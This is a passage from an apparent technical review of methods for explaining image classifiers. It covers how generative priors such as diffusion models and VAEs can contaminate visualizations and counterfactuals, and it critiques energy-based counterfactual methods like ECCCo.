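Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 classes. Half were ordinary ImageNet classes, and the other half contained altered ImageNet pictures. To alter the pictures, they shuffled each picture's quarters for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then visualized units from all three networks with one unchanged generator trained on normal pictures.

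Units for ordinary classes often produced whole, sharp objects in realistic colours, while units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details, depending on the network. Training on normal photographs would not bias the generator towards any of these alterations, so they must have come from the classifiers. Each network also served as its own control, because the generator and the search were the same for both groups of units. The experiment rules out the worst possibility, that the generator is so strong it produces the same attractive picture regardless of what the classifier has learned.

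A second experiment tested why some of the pictures looked odd. The pictures for many dog units showed blobs of fur instead of a dog on four legs, and the one for the "school bus" unit showed the bus off to one side. Either the generator couldn't draw these objects properly, or the units had learned from very varied photographs. Nguyen and colleagues took five such classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and moved all the photographs showing the object in a standard view into new classes. They then trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. The pictures for the new units showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet. The pictures for the units trained on the remaining photographs looked much as odd as before.

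So the generator could draw a whole bus when doing so raised the classifier's score. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs were canonical, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings (a kind of finch), whose units had often given canonical pictures from the start. The percentages don't fully explain the results, since cups came out badly at 18% and joysticks came out well at 19%.

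The generated images also changed as the classifier learned. Early in training, images for the "swimming trunks" unit showed people against a blue ocean, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the trunks themselves. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from the classifier.

All of this shows that the pictures depend on the classifier. To measure contamination, we need to change the generator and keep the classifier the same. Nguyen and colleagues did the opposite. In terms of the tilted distribution, they changed $s(x)$ and held $p(x)$ fixed. Generator A would easily pass their test, because pairing it with a classifier that scores blue patches instead of red ones would turn the patches in the pictures blue. But the branches under the original red patches still came from the generator.

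The training task also made the planted alterations unusually important. To tell a robin from a cut-up robin, a network has to respond to the arrangement of the parts, or at least to the seams between the quarters. CaffeNet never had to make this distinction. A network that only has to tell robins from other things may not respond to the arrangement, in which case the generator will supply it. The experiment shows that DGN-AM can display overall structure in a network that had to learn it, but it doesn't show that CaffeNet had learned it. The whole school buses have the same weakness, because that network had to separate standard views from other views.

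Shuffling, recolouring and blurring all change the whole picture, while many shortcuts are small and local, like a watermark or a source tag. A generator that can produce a blurred picture may still be unable to produce a tag. The evidence is also limited to example pictures that readers have to judge by eye, with no count of how often each alteration appeared.

The altered networks were favourable cases too, because they shared the architecture of CaffeNet, the network whose features the generator had learned to invert. DGN-AM works best on CaffeNet. Its pictures are worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, although both are more accurate classifiers. Their architectures may differ too much from CaffeNet's, or their greater depth may weaken the gradient. A poor picture of a ResNet unit is therefore not evidence that ResNet learned less, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing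 networks would require a more general prior. Even within CaffeNet, DGN-AM draws faces badly, so a researcher who used no other method might not recognize the hidden units that detect human or animal faces.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Newer methods use diffusion models as the prior. *DiG-IN* uses Stable Diffusion with a sampling procedure that adds no further randomness once it has started. The picture then depends only on the starting noise $z_T$ and on two inputs at each denoising step $t$, which are the encoded prompt $C_t$ and the encoding of an empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$. Augustin and colleagues adjust all of these to make a loss $L$ as small as possible:

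$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \; -L\Bigl(\mathcal{D}\bigl(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $z_0$ is the compressed image after denoising, and $\mathcal{D}$ decodes it into pixels. For visualizing a unit, $-L$ is the unit's activation. For making a counterfactual, $-L$ is the log-probability of the new class minus a penalty for changing the background. The encoded prompts can take values that no text would produce, so the prompt bottleneck that Zhou and colleagues described limits the search less.

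Four units of one classifier all responded to water, but the search produced pictures of a different kind of water for each. Each unit responded only weakly to the pictures made for the other three. The generator was the same for all four units, as in the planted tests, so the differences between the pictures must come from the units.

*DiG-IN* can also compare two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, by maximizing $p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$. This finds pictures that $f$ assigns to class $y$ and $g$ doesn't. The paper compares an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which labels a picture by matching it to the text of each class name. The search found waffles that CLIP labeled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labeled "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table that it labeled "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the search found the words "space bar" against a background of outer space.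 Each search started from a picture that Stable Diffusion had made from the class name alone. That picture is a useful baseline because anything already in it came from the generator. Later changes may still add other things that Stable Diffusion associates with them.

DiffExplainer, a 2024 method, also optimizes prompt vectors that don't correspond to words. According to Carnemolla and colleagues, its pictures highlight shapes, colours and textures but often turn into abstract patterns. Their own method, *DEXTER*, has BERT choose one real word for each blank in a way that still lets gradients pass through the choice. The classifier's gradient was too weak to guide the choice alone, so *DEXTER* also records the word with the best average activation so far and trains the vectors in front of BERT's input to make BERT predict that word. About 75% of the pictures activated the target class with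 this extra signal, compared with 12% without it. A language model then captions 50 successful pictures, and another instance turns the captions into a report on the classifier's biases.

Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, argue for using generators trained on very large and varied collections. Many counterfactual methods train a generator for each dataset, which takes a lot of computation and may give the generator the dataset's biases. Zeid and Bender instead use Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM, a diffusion model for tissue images, without further training. To guide the search for counterfactuals, they train a smoothed copy of the classifier that approximates its outputs but has steadier gradients.

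Zeid and Bender need a smoothed copy of the classifier because a strong prior doesn't stop all adversarial changes. Bender and colleagues point out that classifiers can respond erratically to small variations even among realistic pictures. When Zeid and Bender used the original classifier's gradient to change hair colour, only 44.4% of the pictures that changed the classifier's decision also changed the copy's. With the copy's gradient, the figure was 86.7%. This measure somewhat favours their method, since they use a smoothed copy both to guide the search and to evaluate the result.

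*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) returns to training a generator for each dataset but makes the search much faster. Most diffusion methods edit a picture while its noise decreases step by step. *FiRe* instead adds a moderate amount of noise once and keeps refining the picture at that noise level, using a model that predicts the clean picture in a single step. Masks confine the edit to regions that the classifier's gradient marks as important, and the search stops once the new class has a probability of at least 0.85. *FiRe* made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest recent competitor.

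### What the newer evaluations measure

The user study in *DiG-IN* compared its counterfactuals with those from the 2022 method that turned mashed potato into guacamole. Thirty volunteers judged pictures from 30 randomly chosen pairs of classes. They rated *DiG-IN*'s pictures as realistic 76.0% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the older method. They rated *DiG-IN*'s pictures as showing meaningful features of the new class 81.3% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the older method. They preferred *DiG-IN*'s picture in 59.5% of comparisons and the older method's in 18.1%.

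The volunteers could look at training photographs of the new class, but the questions were about the pictures, not what the classifier relied on. The study therefore measured plausibility, and a picture made by Stable Diffusion alone might also have done well. Each *DiG-IN* counterfactual begins as such a picture. A language model captions the photograph, the program replaces the old class name with the new one, and Stable Diffusion redraws the picture before the classifier is involved. In one case, the classifier gave a redrawn dog a probability of 0.00 for the new breed, and the optimization then raised it to 0.99. Comparing those two versions would show what the classifier needed better than comparing the original photograph with the final picture, which is the comparison viewers normally see.

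Stable Diffusion's gaps also affect the results. It doesn't associate the word "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, with a dog, so it drew a person, and the optimization couldn't produce the right animal. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a classifier's weakness if Stable Diffusion can't draw the relevant pictures, though they didn't encounter such a case.

Zeng and colleagues measure how realistic the edited pictures are, whether a face still looks like the same person, how often the classifier's decision changes and how many attributes change besides the intended one. On their higher-resolution smile task, the decision changed 99.9% of the time, and an average of 1.22 other attributes changed. We can't tell from this count whether the generator or the classifier was responsible for the extra changes. The count would rise if the generator added glasses along with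 every smile, but it would also rise if the classifier relied on glasses. A faithful explanation of a classifier that uses a shortcut would therefore score worse.

*FiRe* also removed pacemakers, a possible shortcut, from chest X-rays, which changed the classifier's decision every time. The researchers knew beforehand what should disappear, so this tested the editing and not the ability to discover an unknown shortcut. Zeng and colleagues kept the same generator when they removed or replaced parts of their method to see which mattered. Zeid and Bender did the same when they compared sources for the gradient.

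Carnemolla and colleagues tried to test whether biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion reach the explanation. They started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and counted how many of the final pictures activated the right class. The share was 76.8% with the misleading word and 75.4% without it, and they concluded that the classifier corrects biases from the other models. But this shows only that the search can recover from a bad starting word. Both conditions used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion, so if Stable Diffusion draws snow around every dog sled, it would have done so in both.

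Another test added the main visual cue from each written report to a prompt containing the class name. The share of pictures that activated the class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%, with improvements in 20 of 30 classes. For "rifle", the cue "individuals in dark clothing" lowered the share by 17 percentage points. This is better evidence, because a cue unrelated to the classifier would usually not help. But Stable Diffusion drew the pictures, and adding a cue may have changed other things in them too.

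The written reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. Carnemolla and colleagues trained a classifier to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. *DEXTER*'s report on the older group correctly mentioned that most subjects were female. It also mentioned lighter skin tones and youthful features, which the researchers had not planted. The classifier may have learned these from its training data, but Stable Diffusion may also tend to draw people that way. Participants gave the reports an average of 4.0 out of 5 for identifying the presence or absence of gender bias, but they had been told which answer was correct.

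### Checking generated pictures against real data

The best support for strong priors comes from researchers who used generated pictures to form hypotheses and then tested those hypotheses on real data. For example, Nguyen and colleagues generated videos for a network that classifies human activities. The frames didn't follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network ignored their order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the network's decision hardly changed.

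Augustin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web, for photographs resembling the mistakes they had found in CLIP. They found many that confirmed the mistakes with bridges and spoons, but only a few that fit the "space bar" pattern. The ordinary classifier also labelled some real photographs of waffles "waffle iron", so that mistake wasn't entirely specific to CLIP. CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation photographs as steel arch bridges. The generator can't have caused these errors, because it didn't make the photographs.

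*DEXTER* did well on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water. The words it found all describe backgrounds. They were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the real photographs into groups, then trained a classifier to do well on every group. It was 90.5% accurate on the worst group, compared with 62.6% for standard training. If the words had only reflected what Stable Diffusion tends to draw, they would probably have been much less useful for sorting photographs.

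Zeid and Bender also used explanations to repair classifiers. They planted a shortcut in a set of tissue images by taking the malignant samples from one hospital and the benign ones from another. Retraining with their counterfactuals removed 47.9% of the classifier's errors, compared with 22.2% for the next best method. On faces, where they had made blond hair appear mostly on women, it removed 21.6%, about the same as the best competing method's 21.7%. A generator that hid the shortcut would give the retraining little to correct, so this measurement can detect one kind of contamination. It is probably worse at detecting features that the generator adds, since an irrelevant change may do little harm to the retraining.

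Zeid and Bender credit the result on tissue images to a generator trained on more varied data. The next best method, by Bender and colleagues, uses a diffusion model trained on the dataset, so comparing the two methods is close to comparing their generators. But the methods also differ in how they search and how they limit the edits, which may explain part of the gap of about 26 percentage points.

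The generator may have added a feature to *SCE-LITE-HQ*'s own high-resolution faces. When the method changed hair to blond, it also changed the eyes to blue. Zeid and Bender infer that the classifier uses eye colour, which is strongly correlated with blond hair. An older method didn't show the change, which they attribute to its lower resolution. But the older method also used a different generator, and *SCE-LITE-HQ*'s generator, Stable Diffusion 3, could easily have learned to pair blond hair with blue eyes from its own training pictures. Changing only the eye colour in real photographs and measuring the classifier's score would show whether eye colour affects the score.

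## The case for relying on the classifier alone

Using no external generator avoids doubts like the one about the blue eyes. Altmeyer and colleagues make the most developed argument for this approach. Their method, ECCCo (Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals), uses the classifier itself to determine which inputs are realistic.

The argument starts from how counterfactual methods search. Most of them look for an input $x'$ that minimizes

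$$L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) + \lambda\,\text{cost}(x')$$

Here $y^+$ is the class the researcher wants, $L_{\text{clf}}$ is small when the classifier confidently predicts that class, and the cost penalizes something undesirable, such as a large change to the original. A neural network gives the same label to an enormous number of inputs. All of them have fidelity, so the choice between them depends on the cost and on where the method searches.

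The three sevens described earlier show how much this matters. The classifier was a small network with a test accuracy above 90% and no robustness training. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's 2017 method searches the pixels and penalizes distance from the original, so it barely changed the nine. Schut and colleagues' 2021 method has no distance penalty and looks for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence. That works if the classifier is unsure about unnatural pictures, but this classifier wasn't, so the result looked adversarial. The convincing seven came from REVISE, the VAE method that Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2019.

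Altmeyer and colleagues object that REVISE relies on the VAE, rather than the classifier, to learn what the data look like. REVISE can then produce the same sensible explanation for a classifier that has learned very little about sevens as for one that has learned a lot.

If an explanation looks equally realistic for every classifier, its realism carries no information about any of them. "Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals" compares REVISE, which uses an external generative model, with ECCCo, which does not. It reports the average distance between each method's counterfactuals and real examples of the target class for four classifiers on California Housing, a dataset of house values from the 1990 census. For REVISE, this distance was between 0.61 and 0.63 for all four classifiers. For ECCCo, it ranged from 0.71 to 2.31.

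Altmeyer and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals should be "only as plausible as the model permits". This conclusion requires the classifier to contain something that could take the generator's place. ECCCo relies on that premise, but it doesn't follow from the fact that a generator can hide a classifier's weaknesses.

### Finding a distribution inside a classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it follows $p(x \mid y^+)$, the true distribution of inputs in the target class. They call it faithful if it follows $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$, the distribution that the classifier, with weights $\theta$, has learned for that class.

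An ordinary classifier outputs only $p(y \mid x)$. To get from this to $p_\theta(x \mid y)$, Altmeyer and colleagues use an idea from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. Let $z_y(x)$ be the logit for class $y$, and define

$$p_\theta(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities of all possible inputs and labels add up to one. Dividing this by its sum over the classes gives back the softmax formula, so the definition agrees with every prediction the classifier makes. The negative logit, $E_\theta(x \mid y) = -z_y(x)$, is the energy. Inputs with low energy are probable.

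For a fixed class, $p_\theta(x \mid y^+)$ is proportional to $e^{z_{y^+}(x)}$. This is the tilted distribution with the logit as the score, $\beta = 1$, and a generator that produces every arrangement of pixels equally often. If natural pictures are more probable than static under this distribution, the logits must be the reason.

Grathwohl and colleagues used the idea to train a new kind of classifier, the joint energy-based model (JEM). It is trained both to classify inputs and to give real inputs lower energy than inputs generated from the model. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their JEM was 92.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of a similar design. Altmeyer and colleagues interpret the energy in the same way for classifiers trained without the second goal.

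To see what a classifier has learned, they draw samples from its distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The procedure starts from a random input and repeats

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\phi}{2}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(x_j \mid y^+) + \sigma r_j$$

where $\phi$ is the step size and $r_j$ is random noise from a standard bell curve. Each step lowers the energy a little and adds noise. As *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains, the noise turns a search for the single best input into approximate sampling.

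Correct sampling needs a noise level of $\sigma = \sqrt{\phi}$ and steps that shrink over time. Altmeyer and colleagues follow Grathwohl and colleagues in using $\phi = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, but $\phi = 2$ calls for $\sigma$ of about 1.41. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that these settings no longer give a valid sampler, although they work well in training. Noise about 140 times too small corresponds very roughly to sampling with $\beta = 20{,}000$ instead of 1. The procedure is then close to activation maximization from a random start, and its results are probably closer to peaks of the distribution than to typical samples.

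Altmeyer and colleagues define the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual as its average distance from a set of these samples:

$$\text{unfaith}(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{dist}(x', \hat{x}_i)$$

Here $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_n$ are the samples for the target class. Replacing them with real examples of that class gives the measure of implausibility used for California Housing above. Lower values are better for both measures.

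### How ECCCo searches

ECCCo adds two penalties to the usual search:

$$\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) + \lambda_1\,\text{cost}(x') + \lambda_2\, E_\theta(x' \mid y^+) + \lambda_3\,\Omega(x')$$

In ECCCo, a penalty keeps the counterfactual close to the original, while an energy term pushes it towards inputs that are probable under the classifier's own distribution. ECCCo can compute the energy of any input directly from the logit, so it doesn't need SGLD for this.

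The last term, $\Omega$, comes from conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's single answer into a set of answers. The researcher first runs the classifier on held-out labelled examples and records how poorly each correct label scored, for instance as one minus its predicted probability. The researcher then chooses a cutoff $\hat q$ so that, say, 95% of the correct labels score better than it. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label that passes the cutoff. A clear seven might get the set {7}, and a smudged one {7, 9}. Gradient search needs a smooth quantity, so $\Omega$ adds up a soft version of each label's membership in the set and penalizes the total above a chosen size. This steers the search away from ambiguous inputs.

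Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, criticize this use of conformal prediction. The guarantee that the sets contain the right label depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the held-out examples, and a counterfactual built by an optimizer doesn't come from that source. A penalty also can't ensure that the final set contains only one label. When Bilkhoo and colleagues required a one-label set without correcting for the difference in source, their counterfactual landed in a region with no data. Their correction computes the cutoff from held-out examples near the counterfactual. The results are more plausible, but the method uses the data again, as a generator does in another form.

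### Results

Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets: three artificial ones with two features, three financial ones, and two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). The classifiers included plain fully connected networks (MLPs), JEMs, and ensembles that average five networks of either kind. They also used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for the images. They made about 1.5 million counterfactuals for each artificial or financial dataset and 300,000 for each image dataset.

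The table shows the results for two of the ensembles on California Housing. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches only along the directions in which the data vary most.

| Method | MLPs: unfaithfulness | MLPs: implausibility | JEMs: unfaithfulness | JEMs: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
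| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo has the lowest unfaithfulness, about 9% below Wachter, and by far the highest implausibility. Altmeyer and colleagues regard this as correct, since these networks had not learned realistic inputs. For the JEMs, ECCCo's counterfactuals are much more plausible. But REVISE's counterfactuals for the JEMs are about as faithful as ECCCo's and even more plausible, so an external generator need not do harm when the classifier has learned nearly the same distribution as the generator.

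On MNIST, ECCCo is barely more faithful than REVISE, if at all. For the MLP, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.243 and REVISE's was 0.248, but ECCCo's implausibility was 40% higher. For LeNet-5, both methods had an unfaithfulness of 0.248, and REVISE was again more plausible.

In the full results, REVISE also sometimes beats ECCCo on ECCCo's own measure. It had lower unfaithfulness for all four classifiers on Circles, an artificial dataset, and for three of four on each of two credit datasets. But these averages include failed attempts, and REVISE often failed. On Circles, it changed the classifier's decision only 47% of the time. A VAE can evidently restrict a search so much that it finds no counterfactual.

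Removing ECCCo's energy term raised unfaithfulness for the MLP ensemble in the table from 3.69 to 4.03, which is almost the same as Wachter's result. Removing the conformal term raised it only to 3.70. The case for ECCCo therefore depends almost entirely on whether the energy describes something about the classifier that is worth explaining.

An implausible ECCCo counterfactual is not evidence that a classifier is bad at its task. The MLPs had less realistic energies than the JEMs but classified more accurately. On California Housing, the MLPs were 88% accurate and the JEMs 86%. On MNIST, the single MLP reached 95% and the single JEM 84%.

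### Two classifiers with the same predictions and different energies

Take any classifier and any function $g(x)$, and add $g(x)$ to the logit of every class. The softmax formula gives

$$\frac{e^{z_y(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_y(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}} = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

so no prediction changes for any input. But the energy changes from $-z_y(x)$ to $-z_y(x) - g(x)$, and with it the distribution that the classifier has supposedly learned. It is easy to make such a change in a real network. Adding the same numbers to the last layer's weights for every class is enough.

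Suppose two classifiers each have two classes, "robin" and "other", and the possible pictures are divided equally among the four kinds from the earlier example. The first classifier responds only to red patches. The second is identical, except that it adds 3 to both logits whenever the picture contains a branch.

| Picture contains | First classifier's logits (robin, other) | Second classifier's logits | Probability of "robin", both | Share of first's "robin" distribution | Share of second's |
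|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch and branch | 2, 0 | 5, 3 | 88% | 44.0% | 83.9% |
| Red patch only | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 88% | 44.0% | 4.2% |
| Branch only | 0, 2 | 3, 5 | 12% | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| Neither | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 12% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| **Any branch** | | | | **50%** | **95%** |

A branch never affects either classifier's answer, but by the energy-based definition, the second classifier has learned that robins nearly always come with branches, so a faithful picture of a robin should include one. With $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the value used in all the ECCCo experiments, a branch lowers the second classifier's energy term by 0.3. ECCCo would therefore add a branch whenever drawing it adds less than 0.3 to the distance penalty. The factor $e^{g(x)}$ acts as the classifier's own prior, even though it has no effect on the classifier's decisions. It multiplies the distribution exactly as $p(x)$ does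 in the tilted distribution, so it leads to the same misleading branch that generator A produced.

Splitting the logit into two parts shows where the problem enters ECCCo:

$$z_{y^+}(x) = \log p(y^+ \mid x) + \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$$

The first part depends only on the prediction. With the standard cross-entropy loss, $L_{\text{clf}} = -\log p(y^+ \mid x)$, so the classification and energy terms of the search add up to

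$$(1 + \lambda_2)\,L_{\text{clf}}(x', y^+) - \lambda_2 \log \sum_k e^{z_k(x')}$$

The energy term thus gives somewhat more weight to the classification loss, which the search already included, and adds one new quantity, the logarithm of the sum. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes that logarithm by $g(x)$ and doesn't change the other terms, so the predictions don't determine the new quantity.

Grathwohl and colleagues knew this, and write that their method uses "the extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". This is a strength of a JEM, because its training gives $g$ a definite role. Ordinary training minimizes a loss that depends only on the predicted probabilities, so the loss doesn't favour one $g$ over another. The resulting $g$ is a by-product of the network's architecture, its starting weights and the training procedure.

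A defender of ECCCo could reply that the two classifiers in the example are different networks, and that an explanation of a network may reasonably describe all of it. This is fair if the aim is to study the logit itself, but less helpful to someone who wants to know why a loan application failed, since $g$ had no part in the decision. A defender could also propose fixing the logits by convention, for example by shifting them so that they average zero for every input. Both classifiers would then have the same energy, with branches in 50% of their robins. But that energy would be determined by the predictions, and would no longer contain separate knowledge about what robins look like.

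### What real classifiers' energies contain

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used the same shift to question another kind of explanation, a map that marks a pixel as important if a small change to it would strongly affect the logit. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit adds the gradient of $g$ to this map, so a classifier can have almost any map without changing any prediction. They proposed that the maps from real classifiers usually look sensible because ordinary training happens to bring the distribution implied by the logits fairly close to the distribution of the data.

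To test this, they trained four versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second added a score-matching penalty, which pulls the implied distribution towards the data, and the third added a penalty that pushes it away. The fourth added a penalty on large gradients. They then generated pictures from each network by raising a logit and checked how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

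| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated pictures recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Pulled towards the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The network pushed away from the data classified photographs slightly better than the one pulled towards the data, but generated far worse pictures. The two networks make different predictions, so the experiment is not a pure case of the logit shift. But it does show that trained networks of similar accuracy can have very different implied distributions, so the problem is not only theoretical.

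The ordinary network's recognition rate of 59.5% suggests that its logits contain some information about what the classes look like. But the network also gave higher density to photographs with added noise than to the photographs themselves. A search for low energy in such a network can therefore lower the energy by adding noise, which may explain why ECCCo's counterfactuals for ordinary networks are so implausible.

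Another result from Srinivas and Fleuret is harder to reconcile with the idea that a classifier is the best source for its own explanation. They used each network's gradients to pick out the pixels that should matter least to the ordinary network, then replaced those pixels and measured how much its accuracy dropped. The gradients from the network pulled towards the data picked out unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, so knowledge of the data from a different model improved the explanation.

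Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that activation maximization on logits samples images from this implied distribution and may therefore reveal little about how the network tells classes apart. They advise against explanations based on logit gradients and recommend measuring how probability or accuracy changes when pixels are removed. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses real datasets to test the related assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. It also notes that several popular methods fail simple checks, although their maps look better than plain gradients. This suggests a sensible response to the logit shift, though not a rebuttal of it. Even if the gradients could have been arbitrary, one can test whether they are informative in a particular network.

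Even a JEM's energy can depend on things that have little to do with the label. When Grathwohl and colleagues sorted their model's generated pictures by assigned probability, the top 100 were all cars. Within each class, the most probable pictures had a centred object on a white background, and the least probable had colourful backgrounds. A search for low energy could therefore whiten the background of a counterfactual even if the background hardly affected the classifier's decision.

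### A measure that shares the method's assumption

ECCCo lowers the energy of its counterfactuals, and the unfaithfulness measure compares them with samples that SGLD produced by lowering the same energy, so a good result is partly built in. Altmeyer and colleagues also tried using the unfaithfulness measure itself as a penalty, but dropped that version because it was slow and its counterfactuals were less plausible. If $g$ dominates a network's energy, both ECCCo's counterfactuals and the samples will follow $g$, and the counterfactuals will score as highly faithful.

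*PACE* (2026), a method for counterfactuals on tabular data, has a similar overlap. It defines plausibility as obeying a list of rules that its search also obeys, so the paper describes its perfect plausibility as "expected by construction". Random search restricted by the same rules did equally well. The paper therefore adds a measure that doesn't use the rules, the average distance to the five nearest training examples, which was 0.354 for *PACE* and 0.944 for an unrestricted search. The equivalent for ECCCo would be a test of faithfulness that doesn't use the energy. For instance, one could train a classifier to rely on a known shortcut feature and check whether ECCCo's counterfactuals change that feature more reliably than REVISE's do.

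Other definitions of faithfulness could easily reverse the ranking. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* requires a faithful counterfactual to be a realistic image. It also checks whether the counterfactual changes the decision of a second, retrained classifier, to exclude changes that exploit noise in one network's weights. ECCCo's counterfactuals for an ordinary MLP might well fail both tests, although a weakness peculiar to one network is a real fact about that network. To show where two measures of faithfulness disagree, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separately describes which inputs each measure compares, how it assesses the model's responses and how it combines the results. The unfaithfulness measure mixes the first two choices, because the classifier under study also generates the inputs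 for comparison.

### Changing the classifier

If ordinary training leaves the energy undetermined, one solution is to train the classifier as a joint energy-based model (JEM). In *Do Joint Energy-Based Models Produce More Plausible Counterfactual Explanations?*, a bachelor's thesis that Altmeyer co-supervised, Pezzali (2024) tested whether this is enough, using ECCCo without its conformal term on eight combinations of dataset and network. Compared with ordinary training, JEM training made valid counterfactuals clearly more plausible in two cases and clearly less plausible in two others, with no clear difference in the remaining four. Among JEMs of the same design, how well a model generated data was not consistently related to how plausible its counterfactuals were, with correlations ranging from −0.63 to 0.51.

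This conflicts with Altmeyer and colleagues' claim that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned plausible explanations of the data. But the evidence is weak, because each correlation used only ten models and Pezzali had no time to tune the penalties. Pezzali also measured a model's generative ability as the energy of real data minus that of generated samples, and a very low value can just mean that the samples are poor.

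*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using counterfactuals during training. Each round of training generates counterfactuals for the current classifier and adjusts its weights so that the counterfactuals have higher energy than real examples of the target class. The classifier also learns to correctly label half-finished counterfactuals, which serve as adversarial examples. Adding $g(x)$ to the logits would now change the training loss, so training now constrains $g$, at least around the real examples and the counterfactuals.

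Training the classifier on counterfactuals reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real examples by about 16% across nine datasets. The reductions ranged from almost 60% on Circles to 6% on MNIST, and two datasets showed no significant change. This measure uses real data instead of the classifier's energy, so it avoids the circularity in the unfaithfulness measure. ECCCo worked best for generating the training counterfactuals. REVISE gave smaller and less consistent improvements, and the researchers argue that a classifier can't learn much from counterfactuals that depend largely on a VAE. REVISE's weaker results are perhaps the best evidence so far that the generator's contribution obscures information about the classifier. The researchers also dropped the conformal term because they had concluded that faithfulness depends mainly on the energy.

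*Counterfactual Training* can also start halfway through ordinary training, which reduces the computation needed to adopt it. But it produces a different classifier, so a bank that wants to explain decisions its current model has already made would still have to work with energies that ordinary training left undetermined.

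## Producing images without an external generator

Counterfactual training changes a classifier so that its gradients produce more plausible inputs. Adversarial training, an older technique for defending classifiers against attack, has a similar effect. Other researchers leave the classifier unchanged and either change how they search for images or look through real photographs instead of synthesizing new ones. None of these methods requires an external generative model, but each introduces its own assumptions.

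### Classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights $\theta$ to reduce its average loss $L_\theta$ on labelled photographs. Adversarial training solves a harder problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ to each photograph that most worsens the classifier's performance, and the outer step adjusts the weights to improve performance on the changed photograph. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the changes too small to matter to people.

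Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained networks both ways and compared their representations. A picture's representation $R(x)$ is the list of activations in the next-to-last layer. Starting from a source photograph $x_1$, they used plain gradient descent to match the representation of a target photograph $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

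With an ordinary network, the resulting image had almost the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. With a robust network, it looked like the target whichever photograph the search started from, even when the target came from a class the network had never seen. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the image could change, they could not match the target's representation closely until the limit was much larger than $\varepsilon$, so the effect extends well beyond the small changes used in training.

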